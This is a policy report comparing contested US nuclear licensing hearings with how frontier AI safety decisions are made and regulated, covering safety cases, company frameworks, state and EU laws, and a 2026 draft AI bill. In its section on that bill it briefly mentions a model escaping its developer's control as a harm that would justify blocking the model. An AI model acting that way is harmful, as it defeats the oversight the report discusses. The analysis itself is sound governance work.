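# Nuclear licensing hearings as a model for challenging AI safety decisions

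## How a reactor licence is contested, and how AI safety is decided today

In the United States, nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, people the reactor could harm may ask for a hearing while the NRC considers the application. If they qualify, a licensing board that includes technical experts takes evidence on their objections and rules on them.

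Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have no similar process. A model's developer, the company that trains it, makes the safety determination, which is the decision that the risk of further training, internal use or public release is acceptable. Some governments now require developers to explain these decisions. Reactor hearings are a possible model for also letting outsiders contest such decisions, since the hearings already allow this for a technology whose worst failures are rare, severe and hard for a lay person to assess.

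### The right to a hearing

The right comes from section 189a of the Act (Title 42 of the U.S. Code). In any proceeding to grant, suspend, revoke or amend a licence or construction permit, the Commission (the agency's governing body of up to five members) must hold a hearing if "any person whose interest may be affected by the proceeding" requests one, and must admit that person as a party.

In *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards*, the NRC's lawyers find two conditions in those words. An affected interest requires standing, which is a legal stake in the outcome. A request must include at least one admissible contention, which is a specific, supported objection to the application. Courts have repeatedly given the Commission broad discretion in interpreting these requirements.

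This kind of hearing is a contested hearing, held only if someone requests it and qualifies. Section 189a separately requires the Commission to hold a hearing on every application for a reactor construction permit, even if no one objects. Lawyers call this a mandatory or uncontested hearing, and the NRC changed it radically in 2026.

### One application, from filing to court

*Just Nuclear*, by Righetti, Lewis and colleagues, describes two routes to a reactor licence. A company can get a construction permit, build the plant and then apply for an operating licence, or it can apply for a combined licence that covers both construction and operation. The combined licence is simpler to follow.

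After the company files its application, the NRC staff, who are the agency's engineers and lawyers, decide whether to accept it for review. If they do, they "docket" it and start work on a safety evaluation and an environmental impact statement. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent body whose members the Commission appoints, also examines the application. Most of its meetings are open, and anyone may ask to speak without showing standing. The committee's report is public, but the Commission does not have to follow it.

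Shortly after docketing, the NRC publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, inviting petitions to intervene. Petitioners ordinarily have 60 days, according to the NRC staff summary *Contested and Uncontested Hearing Processes for a Combined License (COL) Application* (2020). The deadline falls before the staff reaches its conclusions, so petitioners have to aim their objections at the company's application. Anyone who wants to add a contention later must show good cause for the delay.

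A petition must identify the disputed issue, explain the basis for the objection, and give the facts or expert opinion that support it. It must also show that the issue is within the scope of the proceeding, that it is material to a finding the NRC has to make, and that there is a genuine dispute with the applicant. The applicant and the staff have 25 days to answer, and the petitioner then has seven days to reply. A licensing board usually decides whether to grant the petition, and there is a limited right to appeal its ruling to the Commission. If the petition is granted, the petitioner becomes a party to the case, called an intervenor.

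The intervenor now gains access to documents. Within 30 days of the ruling, the parties must disclose those relevant to the admitted contentions and update their disclosures every month. The staff also produce a hearing file containing the application, the agency's reports on it and the staff's correspondence with the applicant. The board can give a party access to some sensitive material under a protective order, which forbids the party to share it. A contention may still never reach a hearing. The parties may settle, the dispute may become moot, or the board may grant a motion for summary disposition, which resolves the matter without a hearing.

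If a dispute remains, the evidentiary hearing begins in writing. Under Subpart L of the NRC's procedural regulations, which normally applies, each party files a statement of position with written testimony, and then a rebuttal. The parties also send the board proposed questions for the witnesses. Only the board questions witnesses at the oral session, unless a party persuades it that an adequate record depends on letting that party cross-examine. The parties then file proposed findings of fact and conclusions of law, and the board issues a written decision based on the evidence in the record.

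Under the 2020 procedure, a hearing on a safety issue could begin before the staff published their safety evaluation if that would save time, but a hearing on the environmental impact statement had to wait for the final version. A rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026 starts hearings as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention and is meant to finish most cases in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

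A party that loses before the board may petition the Commission for review. Only a party can then challenge the Commission's final order in court, and federal courts of appeals have exclusive jurisdiction over such orders, as the Justice Department has set out in a brief. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *NRC v. Texas*, the state of Texas and the company Fasken wanted to overturn a licence for a spent-fuel store in West Texas. Both had commented on the draft environmental statement, and Fasken had also tried and failed to intervene. The Court held that neither was a party, because the Atomic Energy Act gives that status only to the applicant and to those who successfully intervene. The vote was six to three, according to the summary in ELR's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

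The board's early ruling on a petition therefore determines whether a hearing takes place and largely determines who can later challenge the licence itself in court. A petitioner whom the agency turns away can still challenge the refusal. Environmental groups did so in a 2024 case that Righetti and colleagues discuss, again over a nuclear waste store, and the court upheld the NRC's decision to reject the contention at issue.

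A combined licence allows one more chance for a hearing, when the plant is nearly ready. The Commission must publish a notice of intended operation at least 180 days before fuel is scheduled to be loaded. Affected people then have 60 days to request a hearing on whether the plant as built meets the acceptance criteria in its licence. Their request must make an initial showing that the plant does not, or will not, meet at least one of those criteria. The law therefore ties hearings to particular steps, and what a challenger may dispute depends on the step.

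### The mandatory hearing and its 2026 revision

Congress introduced mandatory hearings in 1957, when the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, was both promoting and regulating nuclear power and did most of its licensing in private. In 1962 Congress limited the requirement to construction permits. It now also covers combined licences, because these include permission to build. According to Morgan Lewis's *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing*, licensing boards ran the early hearings and examined a wide range of issues in detail, and many of the proceedings lasted years. In 2010 the NRC's commissioners decided to conduct the hearings on combined licences themselves.

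By then the hearing had become an audit of the staff, held at the end of the review. The commissioners questioned the applicant and the staff, who were the only parties, usually for a single day. The public could watch and submit written comments but could not otherwise take part. In 2024 the Commission dropped the oral session, and Righetti and colleagues report that this cut the average length of the process from four months to eight weeks.

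The changes of 2026 went much further. In April the NRC deleted the rules specifying which environmental findings the presiding officer had to make. It reasoned in *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) that section 189a requires a hearing but does not prescribe findings or a format. It then issued its *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), which took effect on 8 June.

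Under the new policy, as Morgan Lewis describe it, the mandatory hearing is a public meeting held near the proposed site about 30 days after the staff accept the application. The Commission has delegated the hearing to the staff, who explain the application and the review process. The applicant may also give a presentation. Members of the public then share up to three hours, with at most five minutes each. People may submit written comments for two weeks afterwards, and the staff write a summary that answers any unanswered questions.

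Campaigners object that this removes an independent check. In TMIA's *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026*, the group Three Mile Island Alert points out that the hearing now comes before the safety review exists and produces no findings. That is right as far as the audit goes: a meeting at the start of a review cannot test the result. The public does gain a chance to speak, which it did not have before, and a good comment might influence the staff. But no decision turns on it. (The group also tells readers that they can request a contested hearing once the review is complete. Anyone who acted on that would probably miss the 60-day window, which opens soon after docketing.)

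The policy does not change contested hearings. They are now the only reactor licensing hearings in which someone outside the NRC staff tests and rules on a disputed safety claim, and they are the part of the system that matters for a comparison with AI.

### Who has to prove what

An NRC regulation, not the Atomic Energy Act, assigns the burden of proof. Under *Burden of proof*, "the applicant or the proponent of an order" bears it unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. In a licensing case that means the company, so if the evidence on an admitted contention leaves the board undecided, the company has not made its case on that point.

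The intervenor must first raise a specific objection and support it. Suppose a company's application includes a study of flood risk at the site, and a town downstream believes the study is too optimistic. The town must identify what is wrong with the study and support its objection, perhaps with a hydrologist's opinion. Simply asserting that the reactor is unsafe is not enough. If the board admits the contention, the company must prove that its flood protection is adequate, and the town does not have to prove that the plant will flood. If the board rejects the contention, the company does not have to prove the point to the board, but it must still satisfy the NRC staff.

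The developer must prove safety to the regulator in every case, but must prove it against an opponent only on the issues that an intervenor has managed to raise. Saying that the developer must prove safety is therefore correct but incomplete.

### Safety cases

The closest equivalent in AI to the safety part of a reactor application is a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of the idea, defines it as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable when people use it in a specified setting. The concept comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer has to explain why its test results add up to an acceptable level of risk, so a list of tests or a certificate that it followed good practice is not a safety case.

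Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch one for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks each of a set of dangerous capabilities. The evidence consists of test results, expert consultations and a report from outside specialists who tried to make the model misbehave. The scope covers who has access and which safeguards are running, and includes a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the tools built around the model. If improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim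 that such a case would be sound.

The developer writes the case, somebody reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator receives it. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, which is close to the NRC's burden of proof. The process has no opposing party. The reviewer may work for the developer, and although an outside auditor or a regulator could review the case instead, neither is a person at risk from the system with a right to an answer.

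That omission matters more if safety cases are easy to get wrong. Buhl and colleagues cite critics who argue that a safety case can create false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners in other industries consider them effective. In 2024, researchers also did not yet know how to give reliable assurance about future AI systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

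### Who decides about AI now

AI developers make safety decisions today under policies they have written. These policies, called safety frameworks, set out a company's general plan for assessing and reducing the risks of its models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. When Buhl and colleagues wrote, 16 companies had promised to publish frameworks and four had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. The frameworks shared a design in which the company names the capabilities that worry it, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and says what extra protections it would need above that threshold.

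The final decision stays inside the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic also publishes risk reports describing the dangers it sees in its models and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. These reports are closer to a published safety case than a framework is, and outside evaluators have reviewed some of them. Reviewers may disagree in public, but the arrangement gives them no way to take the disagreement to a neutral body that could delay a release.

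California has since made part of this voluntary practice mandatory through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force on 1 January 2026. Its main obligations apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

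Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a company fails to publish, to report, to tell the truth or to follow its own framework. The law does not set a maximum level of risk for releasing a model, and no state official has to approve a release. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework would be hard to fault under this law.

New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) is not yet in force. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard that a court could have applied. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to replace the ban with disclosure duties similar to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their frameworks and report safety incidents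 within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general will enforce the act.

The European Union goes further. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to fall in this category. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Meta declined to sign it, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. Signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. They also give the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, a report justifying that judgement, normally by the time the model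 goes on the market.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. This is the closest equivalent to the NRC staff's review, because a public authority receives the company's reasoning and can reject it. But a provider can release a model without the AI Office's approval, and the Office has no duty to reach a decision before release.

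That difference explains much of the gap for outsiders. Section 189a gives people a right to join a proceeding already under way, in which the government must decide whether to grant a licence. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules create no such proceeding before a model's release, so outsiders have nothing to join. The US Congress has not created a federal licence for frontier models either. Californians can report a critical safety incident to the state, certain companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office, and people can try suing a developer in court. But none of these regimes entitles an outsider to a hearing, before the model goes into use, on whether the developer's safety determination is correct.

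## Four views on copying nuclear hearings for AI

Nobody appears to have published a full proposal for NRC-style hearings on AI. Lawyers, regulators and campaigners have argued about nuclear hearings for more than fifty years. The debate over who should check AI developers' work is newer, and few people have taken part in both. The four views below combine the two debates. Most of the people cited have written about only one, so any link between reactors and AI is this report's inference from their arguments, not a position they have taken.

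### Outsiders need a right to contest

This view holds that people who live near a nuclear plant may catch mistakes that the company and its regulator both miss. The company writes the application, and the agency's engineers then spend months questioning the company's engineers about it. The two groups have similar training and methods, which helps them work quickly, but if both take the same assumption for granted, neither is likely to question it. Residents have a strong reason to look for such mistakes, and they can hire experts who have no working relationship with either side.

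Anthony Roisman, a lawyer who had represented intervenors since the 1970s, wrote *Regulating Nuclear Power in the New Millennium* (2009) with Erin Honaker and Ethan Spaner. They defend strong public participation, see intervenors as contributors to safety, and object to rules that make it harder to get a hearing or to test the evidence at one. Similarly, in a 1974 case about the River Bend plant in Louisiana, an appeal board wrote that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that boards had examined. The board did not say how many of those issues led to a safer plant.

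Not all intervenors oppose nuclear power. Some want to stop a plant, and others object to a single feature of it. A state or local government may have no objection but want to make sure the technical review is thorough.

Safety cases can suffer from shared blind spots too. In 2006, a British military Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. QinetiQ, the company acting as independent adviser, did not catch the problem either.

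The closest published idea in AI to an intervenor's contention is the risk case, an argument that a system's risk is unacceptable. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed it in *Safety Cases* (2024), one of the first papers to apply safety cases to advanced AI. Whoever decides on the developer's safety case would read the risk case alongside it, somewhat as a court hears both sides. The aim is to counter confirmation bias, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is.

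In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a developer argues that its model has no dangerous capabilities. In a risk case, an opponent could argue that the testers had too little time to find out what the model can do, or that a year of better prompting will improve its capabilities by more than the safety margin allows. The developer would have to answer these points, which a reviewer who reads only the safety case might never think of.

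Clymer and colleagues wrote about how an institution should review a safety case, not about who has a legal right to be heard. A regulator could adopt their idea by paying its own team to write the risk case. No law in force in California or the EU requires even that. The closest provision, in the EU's AI Act, lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office to a model they suspect poses a systemic risk. Developers have voluntarily let outsiders criticise their reasoning, as Anthropic did when the evaluation group METR reviewed its risk reports.

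People who want a right for outsiders would answer that an institution that appoints its own critic can choose a gentle one, or stop appointing one when the criticism starts to hurt its interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) raises a related worry about the industry's own proposals for slowing AI down. He agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf does not discuss hearings, but his argument supports the main premise behind them, that a company with this much at stake should not have the last word on whether its product is safe.

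This view depends on outsiders having enough information to find a blind spot. A town downstream of a reactor can take its own measurements of the river, but someone contesting an unreleased AI model has no equivalent, because the model, the tests and most of the people who understand them are inside the company.

### Independent experts should review, without opposing parties

The main American proposals of 2026 try to solve that problem by putting expert reviewers inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined the legislation he would like. He assumes that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices: how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A reviewer therefore has to be close enough to see those choices.

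Under the outline, a developer would complete a risk assessment every time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would then test the model. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, the auditors would also stage simulated cyberattacks to test how well a company protects its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to steal to copy a trained model. Other evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee, to judge whether its safety practices are adequate and check that it follows them. Amodei argues that without these evaluators the public will find it hard to trust what AI companies say about safety. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

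Amodei does not compare this arrangement with a nuclear hearing, but it has clear advantages over one. A licensing board decides on the documents and testimony the parties submit, whereas an evaluator inside the company can ask about a test that nobody wrote up, and can do so while the model is still in training. The evaluator can also read material that would be dangerous to share with many opposing lawyers and experts. Nobody has to turn a technical doubt into a legal pleading before the company will look at it.

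In nuclear licensing, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards provides expert review. It examines applications independently but cannot bind the Commission. Amodei wants the state to have more power than that. He thinks the government should be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that presents an unacceptable risk, provided that it follows "a well-defined administrative process" and does not make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The phrase does not specify whether outside parties could take part in the process or only the agency and the developer.

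#### The draft bill of October 2026

A few weeks before the essay appeared, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill also relied on independent evaluators, but gave them and the government much less power. Under the terms described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce.

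To block a model, Commerce would have to go to a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

Safety advocates attacked the draft at once. The journalist Shakeel Hashim objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that it let evaluators certify themselves. He contrasted it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July, which would set standards for evaluators and require them to hold a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding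 audits. The Commerce Department could not have corrected this later, because the draft gave it no power to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

Hashim also described how hard it would be to win in court. The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

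This reverses the NRC's burden of proof, because a model would stay in use until the government proved that it was imminently dangerous. Uncertainty about the evidence would therefore favour release.

Anthropic had a serious reason for involving a court. A government that can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety, and Hashim himself describes Anthropic as a past target of a "capricious executive branch". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He compared the proposed procedure to how courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces or from chemicals. But he accepted that the standard must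 not be so high that the government could never use the power, and said the company was open to changing it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected the comparison, arguing that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. Even in workplace cases, he added, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, under a formal procedure that the developer could quickly challenge in court. The NRC has a similar power over licensed plants. It can make an order effective immediately and hold the hearing later.

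Amodei's November outline is closer to the critics than the October draft was. It calls for licensed evaluators and a government power to block models. It would also leave states free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes that change and Amodei's statement that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Lawsuits give outsiders a way to challenge a developer, but usually only after somebody has been hurt.

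#### The nuclear precedent that Anthropic cited

Cimino's statement refers directly to nuclear law once. He cited the Atomic Energy Act as an example of a federal safety law that overrides state laws, in defence of the parts of the draft that would do so for AI. He is right that the Act leaves radiation safety at reactors to the federal government. But the Act also provides a right to a hearing, so a state that cannot set its own safety standard for a reactor can at least try to become a party and contest the licence.

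Anthropic's draft would have taken away some of the states' power without giving them a comparable right to be heard. Only Commerce could have asked a court to block a model. Hashim reports that the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk, although it kept ordinary liability for harm. Anyone who cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for overriding state law has to account for Congress's decision to combine the override with a right to be heard.

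#### Whether experts can judge safety at all

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, raises a different objection. He expects contested judgement calls under any procedure because the science of AI risk assessment is still so weak. He supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and he thinks giving the government the power to block models is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks to the public against their own benefits. But his group would rather limit the amount of computing that companies may spend on AI research than make each new model depend on a safety case.

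If he is right, the problem affects hearings as much as expert review. A board of technical experts can resolve a dispute about flood risk because hydrologists broadly agree on how to calculate it, but no procedure can create such agreement where it does not exist. A confidential review could hide the disagreement, while a hearing might at least make it public and require written reasons for going ahead. A limit on computing, however, is much easier to check than a safety argument, and there would be less to contest.

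### Hearings bring delay and lawyers' work more than safety

People have complained about the length of nuclear hearings almost since the hearings began. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission rewrote its procedural rules to make licensing more efficient. Bain (1978) wrote in *Informal Rulemaking* that the attempt had failed and delays had grown. He thought nuclear plants had become a less attractive way to produce energy for reasons unrelated to health, safety or the environment.

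President Carter's administration sent Congress a reform bill the same year. *Facilitating the Nuclear Alternative* (1978) describes the bill's main purpose as changing the NRC's trial-type proceedings, which critics had long considered slow and repetitive of states' existing work. President Trump took up the same complaint in May 2025 and ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and streamline its public hearings. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports new reactor designs, also argued for faster hearings that year. The NRC finalised its new hearing rule in October 2026.

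This view concerns what a hearing adds to a review already under way, so people can hold it and still think intervenors are sometimes right. The NRC staff examine the whole application whether or not anyone objects. A hearing takes some of the same engineers away from that work to write testimony, answer motions and defend documents. Delay is also expensive for a company that has borrowed money to build a plant, so an opponent can gain from a long proceeding even if the objection is weak. The company might make a concession that does nothing for safety, or give up.

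How much delay a hearing causes depends on when it takes place. A hearing that starts after the staff have completed their review is on the "critical path", the chain of steps that determines when a project can finish, so each month it lasts delays the project by a month. A hearing that runs alongside the review and finishes first may cause no delay. The Carter bill was meant to take hearings off the critical path where possible, and the earlier start under the 2026 rule has a similar purpose.

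Opponents dispute the basic claim. *NRC should allow the public to fairly participate in its licensing hearings*, an article on the website of the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, calls it an enduring myth that frivolous hearings caused the industry's troubles, and says it is hard to name a plant that they delayed. Even if that is true, serious hearings may have delayed plants, or the prospect of one may have discouraged companies from applying, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things.

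Bain's title points to informal rulemaking, a remedy that would also suit AI. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and then settles the question for every plant at once. An AI regulator could use this process to decide, for example, which tests a developer must run before release, so that nobody had to argue about it again for each model. Outsiders would have a say in the rule but would lose the chance to argue that a particular model is dangerous despite passing the tests.

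#### Why delay means something different for AI

Slow hearings are an even bigger worry with AI than they were with reactors. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, contrasts slow political institutions with AI models, which within four years went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A year-long proceeding could easily end with a decision about a model that its developer had already replaced.

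But some of the people most concerned about AI want it to go slower, so for them the time hearings take is not in itself a reason to oppose hearings. In 1978, by contrast, the government wanted more reactors sooner, and nearly everyone in the debate treated a month of delay as a drawback. Amodei now proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland thinks this would help but wants a longer period, and would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown.

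Delay isn't much of an argument for hearings either. A hearing delays only the models that somebody contests, and the length of the delay is unpredictable and depends as much on the lawyers as on the danger. A fixed waiting period applies to everyone and is much easier to plan for. Someone who wants AI to slow down should probably ask for that directly, and judge hearings by whether they improve decisions.

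#### Fear of capture by established companies

An NRC-style hearing requires a licence to contest, so people who oppose licensing AI would object before hearings were even considered. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would become harder to enforce as the cost of training models fell, and that it would concentrate the market in a few companies.

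Hearings could make that concentration worse. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford lawyers and expert witnesses for every release, and can keep selling its older models while it waits for a decision. A start-up with a single model may not survive the wait. If competitors could file objections, the largest companies would also have a new way to delay their rivals.

Suspicion of this kind already affects how people receive the industry's proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) presents Amodei as asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier developer, and reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz suspected nearly the opposite after reading the company's October draft, that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it cared about enforcing rules on the whole industry. Both suspicions could be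 justified, because a large company can benefit from rules that its smaller rivals struggle to meet and that no regulator is strong enough to apply to the company itself.

### NRC hearings are too weak to copy

Holders of the last view agree that the public needs a way to challenge the regulator, but deny that the NRC provides one. Their best-known early advocate was Harold Green, a law professor at George Washington University. In *Nuclear Power Licensing and Regulation*, Green (1972) observed that the Atomic Energy Commission and the licence applicant were "typically allied" in hearings, and that the opposition came from public groups. He developed the criticism two years later in an article on public participation subtitled "The Great Delusion".

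The agency's staff and the company became allies because the staff reviewed the application and worked through their concerns with the company before the public hearing. By the time the hearing opened, the staff had usually decided that the plant was safe enough and appeared in support of the licence. An intervenor then had to persuade the board that two teams of engineers, one of them employed by the government, were both wrong. The intervenor normally had less money and less time with the documents than either team.

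Green also thought that hearings addressed the wrong kind of question. He argued that deciding whether a plant's benefits justify its risks is essentially a political choice, yet the hearings dealt with complex technical issues. People who did not want to live with the risk at all had to find a fault in the engineering. AI hearings seem likely to cause similar frustration, because someone who thinks that no company should build a system more capable than people would get little from a hearing on whether a company had tested its system properly.

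Parts of this criticism are out of date. Green was writing about an agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split those roles in 1974, and the NRC took over only the regulation. The early deadline for petitions also reduces the problem Green described, though intervenors must now object before they can read the government's assessment. The NRC staff still take part as a party.

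Campaigners say the NRC inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's irritation with public participation. According to the article on Three Mile Island Alert's website, that irritation began in the 1970s, when opponents started using the commission's liberal hearing rules to attack the licensing process. By this account, the NRC's commissioners have been occupied since 1975 with limiting the public's role more than with anything else, and this was the main motive for three decades of licensing reform, including the combined licence. A wish to build plants faster would also explain many of these reforms, though the effect on an intervenor may be similar in either case. Three Mile Island Alert makes a similar argument in its complaint about the 2026 mandatory hearing.

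The first lesson for AI is to be careful about which department houses the regulator. Anthropic's draft bill gave the main role to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. That would partly recreate the arrangement Congress abandoned in 1974. Any department would face pressure to favor American developers, because many people in government believe the United States has to stay ahead of China in AI. Amodei himself writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A regulator that shares this belief will find it hard to treat a leading American developer like any other applicant.

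A weak hearing could even do harm, because a developer that wins can tell the public that an independent board heard and rejected the objections, whether or not the objectors had a fair chance to prove their case. Supporters of this view disagree about the remedy. Green's subtitle suggests that he had little faith in this kind of participation, while the campaigners want the NRC to let the public take part fairly. If the campaigners are right, an AI regulator could use the NRC's basic design and change the rules that make it hard for objectors to win. But the public would do better to press its case in Congress if Green is right that the choice is political.

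### Questions that separate the four views

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Supporters of intervention say hearings have uncovered real safety problems, while critics say they have mostly caused delays. Both claims can be checked against the history of reactor licensing.

Lawmakers would have to decide who could challenge an AI safety decision, because a model used all over the world has no neighbours in the way that a reactor does. They would also have to decide how much a challenger must show before a hearing begins. Asking for too little would invite the delays that the industry complains about, and asking for too much would mean that hardly anyone gets a hearing. Challengers would need access to evidence that only employees and a few evaluators can now see, but this access must not expose model weights or instructions for making a weapon. Somebody would also have to pay for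 experts who can understand the evidence and do not depend on the developers for work.

The four views also imply different answers about who should judge and whether the judges should be able to stop a release or only criticise it. Even a well-designed hearing would be of little use if developers replaced their models faster than a board could rule on them.

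## What reactor hearings found and how long they took

Hearings cannot improve safety much, or cause much delay, unless challengers often get them or companies change their plans because they expect them. The NRC's forecasts give a rough idea of how often hearings take place.

### How many challenges reach a hearing

*The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, reports the estimates behind the hearing rule that the NRC published in November 2026. The agency expects about 15 licensing proceedings a year to attract a hearing request, and it expects requests to succeed in about 60% of them, or nine. About a third reach an evidentiary hearing, which is about five a year if Gayed means a third of the 15, or about three if Gayed means a third of the nine. The article does not specify which.

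These are forecasts, not counts of past cases. They cover licence renewals and power increases at existing plants as well as new reactors, because the rule applies to all three.

The 60% success rate may make a system that campaigners call closed look more open than it is. A petitioner with standing needs only one admissible contention to get in, and many petitions contain several. When it proposed the rule in March, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) noted that boards reject most contentions. An intervenor may therefore be admitted to the case but barred from arguing most of the contentions it raised.

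If boards admit challengers in nine proceedings a year, four to six of those will end in settlement or dismissal before anyone tests the testimony. The totals count objections that led to a repair together with those that failed, so they don't measure how useful the challenges were.

An AI regulator could not apply these percentages to its own hearings either, because they depend on the NRC's rules for admitting challengers and on the kinds of application the NRC receives. A regulator that admitted anyone with a plausible objection would have a very different caseload.

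### What delayed reactors in the 1970s

By the late 1970s, planning, licensing and building a reactor took ten or eleven years, up from six or seven a decade earlier. While Congress considered President Carter's reform bill, a House subcommittee asked the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office to look into the causes. Ehrlich (1979), in *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, measured delay as the gap between a step's target date and its actual date.

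Ehrlich studied a sample of 24 projects that received construction permits in the mid-1970s. The NRC aimed to finish each review in 21 months, but the average review took ten months longer. Ehrlich used the NRC's history of each project to identify what had delayed it.

| Cause of delay in licensing | Projects affected, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Basic reactor design, including emergency cooling | 8 |
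| Geology and earthquakes | 7 |
| Containment of radiation | 6 |
| Public participation | 6 |
| Slow agencies or late data | 5 |
| Other government bodies | 3 |
| Weather and water | 3 |
| The company's finances or management | 3 |
| Accidents from outside, such as a plane crash | 2 |
| Other features of the site | 2 |
| Competition law | 1 |
| Doubts about whether the plant was needed | 1 |

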